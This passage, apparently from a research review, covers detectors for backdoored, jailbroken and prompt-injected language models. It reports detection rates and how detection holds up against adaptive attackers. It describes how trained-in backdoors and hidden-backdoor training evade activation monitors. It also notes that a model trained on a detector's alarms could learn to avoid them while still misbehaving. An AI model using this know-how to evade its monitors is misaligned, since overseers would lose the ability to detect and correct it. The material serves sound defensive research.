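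For the backdoor tests, Min and colleagues trained 56 models, combining four base models, seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours (insulting the user and refusing harmless requests). Without a detector, the triggers nearly always worked. The jailbreak and injection tests used models without backdoors. All figures in the table are percentages, and none of these attacks took the detector into account:

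| | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | 9.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| The same, leaving out two models | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| False positive rate in backdoor tests | 12.5 | 15.2 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Scripted role-play jailbreaks caught | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Softer role-play jailbreaks caught | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
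| Gibberish-suffix jailbreaks caught | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Plain harmful requests caught | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| False positive rate in jailbreak tests | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |
| Text injections caught | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Code injections in emails caught | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Code injections in coding questions caught | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |

One method that used no attack labels did impressively well on three different threats, but its false positive rate is a serious drawback. The rate averaged 12% to 16% on the backdoor tests, so the monitor would withhold about one in seven answers to ordinary prompts. If attacks were rare, almost all its alarms would be false. The rate was similar on the injection tests, at 13% to 19%.

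The larger Qwen model's better results are partly due to its higher false positive rate. It caught 92% of plain harmful requests, for example, but flagged 22% of normal prompts. On these requests, AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose from 0.805 on the smaller Qwen model to 0.937 on the larger one, so much of the improvement is probably real.

### Whether engineers can sample normal behaviour

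The table's second row leaves out one backdoored Llama model and one backdoored Qwen 14B model, on which the attacks still succeeded about 77% of the time. Min and colleagues excluded them because both also produced backdoor-like outputs on clean inputs. The detector had learned this misbehaviour as part of normal behaviour, so it didn't stand out. An operator can't exclude a model after seeing detection fail, although they might notice anyway if a model insulted users without a trigger.

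Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that the model behaves normally on trusted inputs, but in practice someone has to check those inputs or have another reason to trust them. A trusted set is therefore also labelled data, but every example has the same label.

The trusted set also has to match what the model will be used for. Min and colleagues found that calibrating on general instructions did not work for email or coding questions. For each injection test, they recalibrated the detector on 80 clean examples from the same setting. A general assistant would need either a separate calibration for each domain and a way to choose between them, or one broad calibration with a wider normal range.

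Even with matching data, the false positive rate exceeded its 10% target. The researchers attribute this to the small number of calibration examples. But random error from 200 examples would typically move the rate about two percentage points up or down, whereas the rate was above 10% in all 42 backdoor tests on Gemma and the two Qwen models. Another possible cause is that step 5 leaves each example out when estimating the correlations, but step 2 includes it when computing the means and standard deviations. This would make the calibration examples look slightly more normal than new inputs.

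Engineers can respond to false alarms by adding the harmless inputs to the trusted set, but this can make the detector miss attacks. In the example with two activations, if engineers added equal numbers of harmless inputs at (12, 0) and (−12, 0) until these made up about 5.2% of the trusted set, the first activation's variance would reach 16 and the added inputs' distance would fall to 3. An attack at (10, 0) would then score 2.5 instead of 3.3, and the detector would miss it. A nearest-neighbour score would be better in this case because it works with separate clusters.

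### Attacks that stay in the normal range

How well the detector caught injected code depended heavily on what was normal in the context. On Llama-3, it caught all the code injections in emails, where code is out of place, but only 43% in conversations that were already about code, where malicious code is just as harmful but less unusual.

In the injection tests, Min and colleagues compared each injected prompt with a clean version of the same prompt, which rules out topic as an explanation for the higher scores. Length doesn't explain them either, since longer injections tended to raise the score less. However, the injections followed fixed, fairly conspicuous templates, and the clean versions contained no harmless text in the same format. Kale and Vishwanath's ordinary probes flagged nearly all harmless look-alikes of this kind, and this detector might do the same.

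Some failures don't produce outliers. Min and colleagues also tested whether the detector could predict when a model would wrongly answer questions about common misconceptions, and AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.58. On Llama, layer scores were more spread out before wrong answers than before right ones, but the overall distance did not detect this. The pattern did not appear on Gemma. Measuring the spread might therefore help on some models, but the researchers used labelled right and wrong answers to find the pattern.

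The best layer to monitor also varied. Jailbreaks caused the largest deviations in early layers, injections mostly in middle layers, and backdoors usually in middle or late ones. When the researchers monitored only the third layer from the end, backdoor attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on Gemma but 14.2% on the smaller Qwen model. When they monitored all layers, the rates were 0.7% and 0.9%. Without labelled attacks, an operator could not tell whether monitoring that single layer would work on their model. Using all layers is safer, but the researchers still used attack data to help assess the method's design. They compared 16 candidate measurements on Llama-3 and found that the change between layers best separated attacks from normal inputs.

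EleutherAI's experiments with the Alice and Bob models test more directly whether a different mechanism produces activations outside the normal range. On Llama it often didn't, since activations in the two kinds of context were closer together than on Mistral. Llama nevertheless had a lower average loss across the tasks than Mistral, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*.

EleutherAI also ran an exploratory test on adversarial images. On a standard image classifier, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier designed to withstand adversarial examples, it did no better than chance, and attribution patching did slightly better than chance at most layers. Only the result on the standard classifier fits the claim in EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* that adversarial images are relatively easy to detect with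 off-the-shelf techniques.

EleutherAI doesn't explain the difference. Small changes to an image may have less effect on a robust classifier's activations, or an attack may have to imitate another class more closely to succeed. A more basic problem is that a classifier may mislabel an adversarial image for one of its normal reasons. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples exploit real regularities in image classes that people had not noticed. If the classifier also relies on these regularities for ordinary images, even a perfect mechanistic anomaly detector should pass the adversarial image, while a supervised detector might still recognise the attack.

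### The same jailbreaks with and without labels

Min and colleagues compared their detector with a supervised one, *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024), on the same jailbreaks. *LLMScan* measures how a model responds when parts of its computation are disturbed. It replaces each token of the prompt with a dash, one at a time, and measures how much a selection of the model's attention scores change. It then skips each layer in turn and records the effect on the model's score for the first token of its answer. Five statistics summarise the effects of the tokens, and each layer adds one number, so a model with 32 layers gives 37 numbers per prompt. A small neural network classifies the prompt from these numbers.

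In one example, Zhang and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the Roman Republic. A few layers had much larger effects than the rest when the model answered truthfully, but the effects were spread more evenly when they told it to lie. They trained a separate classifier for each dataset on 70% of the labelled examples and tested it on the rest. AUROCs were usually above 0.95 for lies, jailbreaks, toxic answers and backdoors.

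These are the mean AUROCs from the comparison by Min and colleagues:

| Model | Fingerprinting | LLMScan | LLMScan's lead | Lead on jailbreaks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.834 | 0.997 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.910 | 0.996 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.935 | 0.998 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.969 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The means cover three kinds of jailbreak and plain harmful requests. The plain requests account for much of the difference. On Llama, fingerprinting had an AUROC of 0.647 on plain requests, while LLMScan had 0.986. The model's internal computation therefore contained information about whether a request was harmful, but distance from normal examples mostly did not reflect it.

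LLMScan's lead was smallest on the largest model. Within the Qwen family, the lead fell from 0.09 to 0.03, which may mean that labels matter less as models improve, though two sizes are not enough to establish this. The lead can't be due to labels alone, because the two detectors measure different things. LLMScan runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took between 4.7 and 25 seconds in these tests, while fingerprinting uses only the model's normal run.

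Min and colleagues trained LLMScan on the same kind of attack that they tested it on. The comparison therefore measures what an operator loses by having no labels for a known attack, but it doesn't test detection of new attacks, which are the main reason to avoid relying on labels.

In a smaller experiment closer to that question, Min and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on fingerprinting's own layer scores for Llama-3, each time leaving out one kind of backdoor trigger and testing on it. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time against the best of four classifiers, compared with 9.4% against the unsupervised detector. Labels for some triggers seem to have helped against others. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because all the triggers caused the same two behaviours and a higher false positive rate could also have lowered the success rate.

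### When a few labels are worth using

Jenner and colleagues point out that a realistic problem often comes with more information than the standard version of MAD allows. Developers may have records of failed tampering, a few real anomalies, or artificial ones they made themselves. The researchers say they would certainly want to use records of failed tampering if they had them.

The least demanding use of labelled attacks is to test a detector, since normal inputs can't show how many attacks it will catch. If a detector flags 18 out of 20 known attacks, its recall on attacks of that kind is probably between about 68% and 99%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to reveal that a detector that works on Mistral fails on Llama. Engineers can also use a few labelled attacks to choose a layer or a measurement, as long as they keep other kinds of attack for the final test.

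Training a detector on labeled examples makes most sense when the same attack is likely to return, as with jailbreak scripts that people share, and when engineers can also supply harmless inputs that resemble it. Without these, the detector may learn only the style of the attack, as did the probes that Wang and colleagues tested.

A monitor can combine the two approaches simply by raising an alarm if either detector does. The false positive rate is then at most the sum of the two rates, so setting each at 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%. Combining them this way would gain nothing in the example with two activations, since the distance already catches the known attack, but it would help with known attacks that stay in the normal range, such as plain harmful requests to Llama. Requiring both alarms would reduce false positives, but the monitor would then miss every new attack that the supervised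 detector misses.

Engineers can also combine the scores before setting a threshold, as Feng and colleagues did when they supplemented a guard model with distance scores. Min and colleagues went further by training classifiers on layer scores, using labels to determine how much weight each unsupervised score should get.

Another option is to choose a better representation before looking for outliers. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) studies jailbreaks that hide a harmful goal behind an innocent framing. Its detector separates the goal from the framing in the model's activations, then compares the framing with that of benign prompts. Accuracy was similar for goals absent from the calibration data. This addresses the weakness of the distance over 4,096 activations, most of which had nothing to do with the attack.

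An operator who starts without labels will collect some as reviewers examine the flagged cases, and can use them to gradually improve the detector. Johnston and colleagues compare their offline tests to this situation. Improving the detector this way is reasonable when an occasional missed attack does little damage. If the first attack could be catastrophic, the operator needs a detector that catches it without earlier examples. The paper's online tests represent this harder problem.

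## Detectors facing an adversary who knows them

Nearly all results so far come from attacks designed without regard to the detector. A real attacker can read the paper that describes the detector and may be able to run a copy of it.

### Knowledge, control and the order of moves

The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025) sorts them partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. An attacker might know:

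- nothing about the detector, and use whatever already works against the model;
- the method, for example that the monitor measures the Mahalanobis distance at every layer, but not which trusted inputs or threshold the operator chose;
- the exact detector, and be able to check every attempt against a copy before using it.

An adaptive adversary knows the method or the exact detector and designs the attack around that knowledge.

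Vassilev lists the capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access to the model. A jailbreak writer controls only the input. Someone who plants altered pictures in a public dataset controls some of the training data, but not how a developer uses it. An attacker who trains a model and then publishes it has controlled the whole training process. This is the hardest case for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the attacker built the network whose activations the detector reads.

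An attacker might also get examples into the trusted set. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues added images containing the trigger to their trusted set, the AUROC of class-clustered correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.988 at 1% contamination and to 0.968 at 2%, with a larger drop at 5%.

The order in which the attacker and the operator commit also matters. Once an operator deploys a jailbreak monitor, attackers can look for gaps in it for as long as they like. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a published model has to finish before the operator chooses a detector. The attacker can prepare for existing detectors but has little idea how to prepare for one the operator invents later.

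### Fixed attacks and chosen attacks

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets out standards for testing defences against adversarial examples. It describes tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". A defence has to pass them, but passing is weak evidence, because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, and an attack may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adapted it to that defence.

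Tests with fixed and adaptive attacks also measure different quantities. Suppose an attacker has a set of targets, such as harmful requests, and several attacks that would work on each if there were no detector. A fixed test uses one attack per target and measures

fixed recall = share of targets on which the detector flags that attack

An attacker who can choose needs only one attack to get through, so the relevant quantity is

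adaptive recall = share of targets on which the detector flags every available attack

For example, if a detector faces three attacks on each of ten requests and catches each attack on nine of the ten, its fixed recall is 90% for any one attack. If the three misses fall on different requests, an attacker who picks the right attack for each request succeeds on three of them, so adaptive recall is 70%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks example by example rather than by their averages.

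Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures, which an adversary might find by searching for them deliberately. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If a detector has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. But an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds sets off an average of 19 alarms first, and the operator could block the account long before that. An attacker with a copy of the detector can make the failed attempts in private, so the operator may see only the one that works.

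In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published detectors of adversarial images against attacks designed to evade them, and all ten failed. Researchers have since also defeated monitors that read language models' activations, according to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.

### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should begin with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand only small changes to an image, a large change that defeats it is worth knowing about but doesn't contradict the claim.

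The evaluation should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The operator may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness can qualify. For example, functional attribution samples random changes to the model's parameters, and an operator could keep those samples private. But an attacker with the model could generate similar samples the same way, so secrecy may not help much. A trusted set is easy enough to replace, but evaluators would have to test whether attackers can infer its statistics from the detector's decisions.

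Carlini and colleagues then recommend that researchers:

- attack the complete system, detector included, with attacks designed for it;
- use several attacks that really differ, and not only those used in training;
- plot the attacker's success against the attacker's strength, up to the point where attacks always succeed;
- check that success rises with strength and that adaptive attacks beat standard ones;
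- report accuracy on normal inputs and, for a defence that rejects inputs, a curve of the trade-off at every threshold;
- release the code and the trained models.

The checks on success rates guard against the common mistake of treating a faulty attack's failure as good evidence that the detector works. An attack that succeeds less often when the attacker has more freedom is probably faulty. The researchers warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

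For a monitor facing rare attacks, it is also important to measure recall at a very low false positive rate and how often the attack works with the detector switched off. Avoiding a detector may weaken an attack, so without the second figure nobody can tell whether the detector caught the attack or the attack had stopped working.

### Fingerprinting under pressure

Few proposals for detecting anomalies without attack labels include an adaptive test. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* includes one in which the attacker controls the training of the backdoored model, knows the whole detection method and tries to keep the detector's score low. A "pressure" setting determines how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection.

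Min and colleagues ran the test on Llama-3 8B, with backdoors that make the model insult the user. They tested both the full detector, which combines all 32 layers, and a version that monitors only the third layer from the end. With no pressure, neither version let any attack through. The table gives the percentage of attacks that got through at higher settings:

| Trigger | Layers monitored | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 5 |
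|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | All | 0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Single word | One | 27.5% | 97% | 90% |
| Contextual phrase | All | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Contextual phrase | One | 0% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Instruction | All | 0% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Instruction | One | 0% | 35% | 100% |

At the mild setting, no attack got past the full detector. At the strongest setting, 76.5% of attacks with the instruction trigger got past it, compared with 16.5% for the single word and 4.0% for the contextual phrase. The average of the three is about 32%, but this understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the trigger, because they would choose the instruction.

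Monitoring all the layers remained much more effective than monitoring one because a backdoor has to change the model's computation somewhere to change its output. Suppose a trigger shifts the score of each of 32 layers by two standard deviations, and ignore correlations between layers. The squared distance then rises by 32 × 4 = 128. For normal inputs it averages 32, with a standard deviation of 8, so the attack is easy to detect. If the attacker makes one layer look normal, a detector that reads only that layer misses the attack, but the all-layer distance still rises by 124. To evade the full detector, the attacker has to shrink the deviations in almost every layer while keeping the backdoor working. This may be possible, and evidently was for the instruction trigger.

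Min and colleagues argue that there is a limit to what the attacker can achieve. Raising the pressure from 2 to 5 hardly helped with the single word or the contextual phrase, and they suggest that raising it further would stop those backdoors from working reliably. That is plausible, but success with the instruction trigger rose from 0% to 76.5% over the same range, so little change with the other two is not good evidence of a limit. The test also stops at 5, when success had not yet leveled off for every trigger.

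The results are also harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the backdoors worked at each pressure with the detector off, or the false positive rates on the adaptively trained models. For ordinary versions of the same three backdoors, the false positive rate was between 13% and 17.5%. A stricter limit on false positives could let more attacks through.

### A model trained to hide its backdoor

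Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on a version of Gemma 2 2B whose creators had trained it to hide its backdoor from activation detectors. The trigger is the deployment tag from their simple test, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt. These are the AUROCs for the hidden backdoor, next to those for a model trained on the same trigger without any attempt at hiding:

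| Detector | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis distance on normalised activations | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |

TED (topological evolution dynamics) tracks across layers how close an input's activations are to those of known examples with the same predicted class. It scored 0.910, the highest of the activation detectors. The autoencoder did worse than chance, usually rating triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones.

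The training targeted only one of these detectors, a Mahalanobis distance combined over eight of the model's 26 layers, but the other three activation detectors also got worse. Training to evade one detector can therefore weaken others that use the same activations, which is another reason not to rely on running several activation detectors together.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe functional attribution as invariant to this attack because it doesn't depend on activation patterns. The perfect score is consistent with that description, but it doesn't test functional attribution against an adversary who targets it. When the researchers explain why a hidden mechanism should stand out, they assume an attacker who wants to leave ordinary behaviour intact. Their explanation doesn't cover an attacker who also expects functional attribution and trains the model to evade it. Such training would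 take a lot of compute because the detector does, but no result shows whether it would take too much to be practical.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that an operator may gain a great deal from introducing a detector that measures something other than activations, when the attacker has prepared for activation detectors and can no longer change the model. The advantage could disappear once attackers expect the new detector.

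Running functional attribution only as a second check would also lose much of this advantage. A Mahalanobis first filter with an AUROC of 0.660 would miss many triggered prompts unless it flagged a large share of normal ones.

### Hardening a detector after an attack

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested TED on image classifiers with backdoors designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. The attackers controlled only the training data. The modified detector, also called TED-LaST, compares an image only with clean examples of its predicted class and gives more weight to layers that separate that class well from the others.

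The narrower comparison matters because the original TED learned one normal range from all classes together, so a triggered image could pass by looking normal for any class, even one the classifier had not predicted. However, the operator needs correctly labelled clean images for every class, 200 per class in these tests.

The following recall figures, in percent, come from converting the precision and F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) that Mo and colleagues report:

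| Dataset and trigger | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 4 | 57 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10, small patches | 1 | 70 | 91 |
| Traffic signs, blended pattern | 7 | 96 | 97 |
| Traffic signs, small patches | 4 | 44 | 100 |

False positive rates were between about 4% and 8%. A detector can score well on fixed attacks and still fail against an adversary who knows it. STRIP had the highest average rating of the existing defences in the BackdoorBench comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, but here it caught at most 7% of triggered images.

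TED-LaST's results need the same caution, because Mo and colleagues designed it after studying these attacks. They also built stronger attacks by combining known techniques, and TED-LaST kept its precision above 90% against those. But none of the attacks targeted TED-LaST's particular choice of comparisons and weights. The tests show that designers can repair a detector once they know how attackers avoid it, which is useful if they can update it faster than attackers adapt.

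### Tests on monitors for deployed models

Supervised monitors have faced much more determined attackers than mechanistic anomaly detectors have. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found an attack that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

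For attacks on other versions, the researchers also report 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries on an older system and 2 in 226,000 on a redesigned one. The redesigned system's failure rate is about half the older one's, but two failures are too few for a reliable comparison. The 95% interval for the redesigned system runs from about 0.001 to 0.032 failures per thousand queries, and the older system's rate of 0.019 is well within it.

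Results like these also depend on who does the testing. For one intermediate version, testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found no attack that got the system to answer every target question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report both findings; the programme's results alone would have made the system look stronger than it was. The testers worked by submitting queries, so even 1,700 hours of attacks do not test how well the system would withstand someone with a private copy.

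*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of plain harmful requests but only 2.4% of the same requests modified with publicly known jailbreaks, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks. The known jailbreaks seem to have made the requests easier to detect. But the probe missed 42.5% of a new set of disguised requests.

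The attacks in the new set weren't adapted to the probe, although the researchers call the set "adaptive red teaming". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote each request in a single pass. The 42.5% miss rate therefore applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, and one who tuned requests to the probe might evade it more often. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

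A different probe in the same study missed only 3.9% of the disguised requests, but it flagged 44% of long, ordinary coding prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. An adaptive test that measured only misses would have ranked this probe above the selected one, even though its false alarms make it less useful in practice.

### Gaps in the evidence

The most informative missing experiment would give an attacker control of a model's training and have them target functional attribution from the start. The results would need to include a curve of the attacker's success against the pressure applied, recall at a low false positive rate, and the backdoor's success with the detector off. A further version could have the attacker target functional attribution and an activation detector at once. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect the two methods to complement each other but leave measuring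 this to future work.

Min and colleagues have tested fingerprinting against adaptive backdoors, but not against other adaptive attacks. Their jailbreaks and prompt injections were fixed, and they list adaptive versions as future work. The results of such tests are hard to predict. An attacker using jailbreaks or prompt injections cannot alter the model's parameters, which should help the defender, but can keep trying new inputs after the operator deploys the monitor.

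An adaptive test would add little on the Alice and Bob tasks where activation detectors already did no better than chance, because an attacker would not need to hide anything.

Every attacker in these experiments was also a person, or a program that a person had set up to avoid a known detector. A model that developed hidden aims by itself might not try to look normal to a particular detector, which could make it easier to catch than the hidden backdoor in Gemma. But if its developers used the detector's alarms as a training signal, they would turn the model into an adaptive adversary, because training would reward it for avoiding alarms whether or not it stopped misbehaving.

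## What can be proved about detection

A proof can cover every attacker that satisfies its assumptions, whereas an adaptive test shows only that a particular attacker failed. Florian Tramèr proved that detecting slightly altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Researchers at ARC later worked out when a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger as it arrives, and when no efficient method can.

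### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) studies detectors, which are classifiers that can reject an image instead of labelling it. A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so to be robust it has to label all those images correctly. The detector's task sounds much easier, because it can reject an altered image without knowing what the image shows.

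Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at distance ε can turn it into an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.
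3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, take an image x on which the detector is robust at ε, and suppose an attacker moves it by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is sure to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different image x′ first, but

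d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, and any label the detector gives it is correct. The new classifier is therefore right in both cases. If the detector is robust on 90% of images at ε, the classifier is robust on at least 90% at ε/2.

The guarantee covers only half the distance because the search has to start from the altered image. If the attacker could move x by the full ε, a search of radius ε/2 might miss x and find an image 1.5ε away from x, where the detector's guarantee does not apply. Error-correcting codes have the same limitation. If a sender writes every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

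The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every image within ε/2 of one that it labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the classifier mislabels the result. The image halfway between the two is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. The halfway image is also within ε/2 of the altered image and has a different label, so the detector rejects the altered image.

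Both constructions are far too slow to use because each has to search an enormous number of images, but neither needs more training data. Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be a breakthrough, because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can already make a classifier robust on 100% of its training images. It is less robust on new images, and nobody knows how to fix that with more computation.

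### What published detectors implied

Suppose a paper reports a CIFAR-10 detector that is robust on 90% of images at a distance of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies a classifier that is robust on 90% of images at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. The paper therefore implicitly claims to beat that record by about 11 percentage points, although its claim about detection sounds much more modest.

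Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary classification error from 100%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best then available, though none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. For example, the results for the detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%.

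The discrepancy arises mainly because most of the researchers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they held against the worst possible attack. Many of these detectors later failed completely against stronger attacks.

The check also exposed a detector that its designers had tested with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an ordinary error of 5%, missed up to 19% of attacks, and had a false positive rate of up to 20%. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, at a distance where the best classifier reached 10%. On handwritten digits, the designers had allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could have turned one digit into another, so the designers' attack must have been too weak.

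Provably robust defences fit the theorem closely. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a detector was provably robust on 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier was provably robust on 33% at 8/255 and the detector on 32% at 16/255.

The same check works for a new detector if its designers report the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks at the same threshold. An AUROC doesn't give these two rates, so the check can't be applied to functional attribution's AUROC of 0.982 against one attack on images.

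### Detectors that read activations

The theorem also applies to a detector that reads activations, because the network computes those activations from the image. If h(x) is the list of activations for image x and s is the scoring rule, the detector's score is s(h(x)), which depends only on x. The network and its monitor together therefore turn each image into a label or a rejection, which is all the proof requires.

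The theorem therefore covers the Mahalanobis distance, probes, attribution patching, and functional attribution with a stored set of altered parameters. Tramèr notes that it extends easily to detectors that use randomness. It does not directly cover offline detectors, whose output for one image also depends on the rest of the batch. Reading activations may help engineers find a good detector, but a detector that caught every adversarial change within a given small distance would still imply that a classifier exists, though a slow one, that is equally robust to changes within half that distance.

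The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and a right answer that stays the same for all inputs within that distance. These conditions suit small changes to images but not many other attacks. For example, researchers usually measure an adversarial patch by how many adjacent pixels it covers. Tramèr points out that this isn't a true distance. Two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one patch of twice the size. In text, the second condition can fail because adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

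Tramèr's proof doesn't fit backdoors well either. A backdoor detector only has to catch inputs that contain the trigger, so its designers don't claim that it withstands every small change to an input. If the classifier in the proof used such a detector, the classifier's search could find an accepted image with the wrong label. And a model that misbehaves strategically may do so on an ordinary, unaltered input, so there is no clean original for the search to find.

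### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, developed a theory for backdoors that doesn't depend on distance. They describe detection as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The defender commits to a detection strategy, which the attacker knows. The game then goes as follows:

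1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on no more than a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

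The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on random inputs, but never sees both functions. A class is defendable with, say, 99% confidence if some strategy wins at least 99% of the time against every possible attacker.

Step 2 makes defence possible. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, treat either one as honest and the other as backdoored, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the backdoored function from the honest one.

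The attacker also has to choose f before learning the trigger. Suppose each function in F returns 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could make it the special input of f and choose a different special input at random for f*. The defender would then receive a function with one special input, along with an unrelated random input, whether the function was f or f*, and could only guess which it was.

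### Learning as a defence

How often the defender can win depends on ε and on how flexible the functions in F are. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that output 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for the rest have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single number either way, but given two numbers, they can never label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

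If F has VC dimension d and the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest confidence the defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The proof puts this confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above one half. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time, and no strategy can guarantee more than about 99.95%.

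The defender does this by relearning the function from scratch. In the example, they run the function they received on about 200,000 random inputs, learn a new function from the outputs, and check what it predicts for the input in question. They repeat this many times with fresh samples and take a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the output of the function they received, they flag the input.

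This works because f and f* agree on nearly every input. Even if the defender has received f*, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including an input where the two differ, so the defender is usually learning f. The trigger was drawn at random after the attacker chose f, so it is independent of f, and the learned function gets it wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The vote therefore usually recovers f's answer on the trigger, which differs from f*'s.

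If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can reduce the defender to guessing. They take d equally common inputs that F can label in every possible way, choose the labels at random, and flip only the trigger's label. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender can't tell from them whether one was flipped.

Christiano and colleagues also proved almost as strong a guarantee for a defence that doesn't learn from scratch. The defender picks a random function from F, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the one they received, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input. The researchers suggest approximating this for a neural network by making random changes to its parameters. Functional attribution also samples nearby networks, but it doesn't compare their answers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

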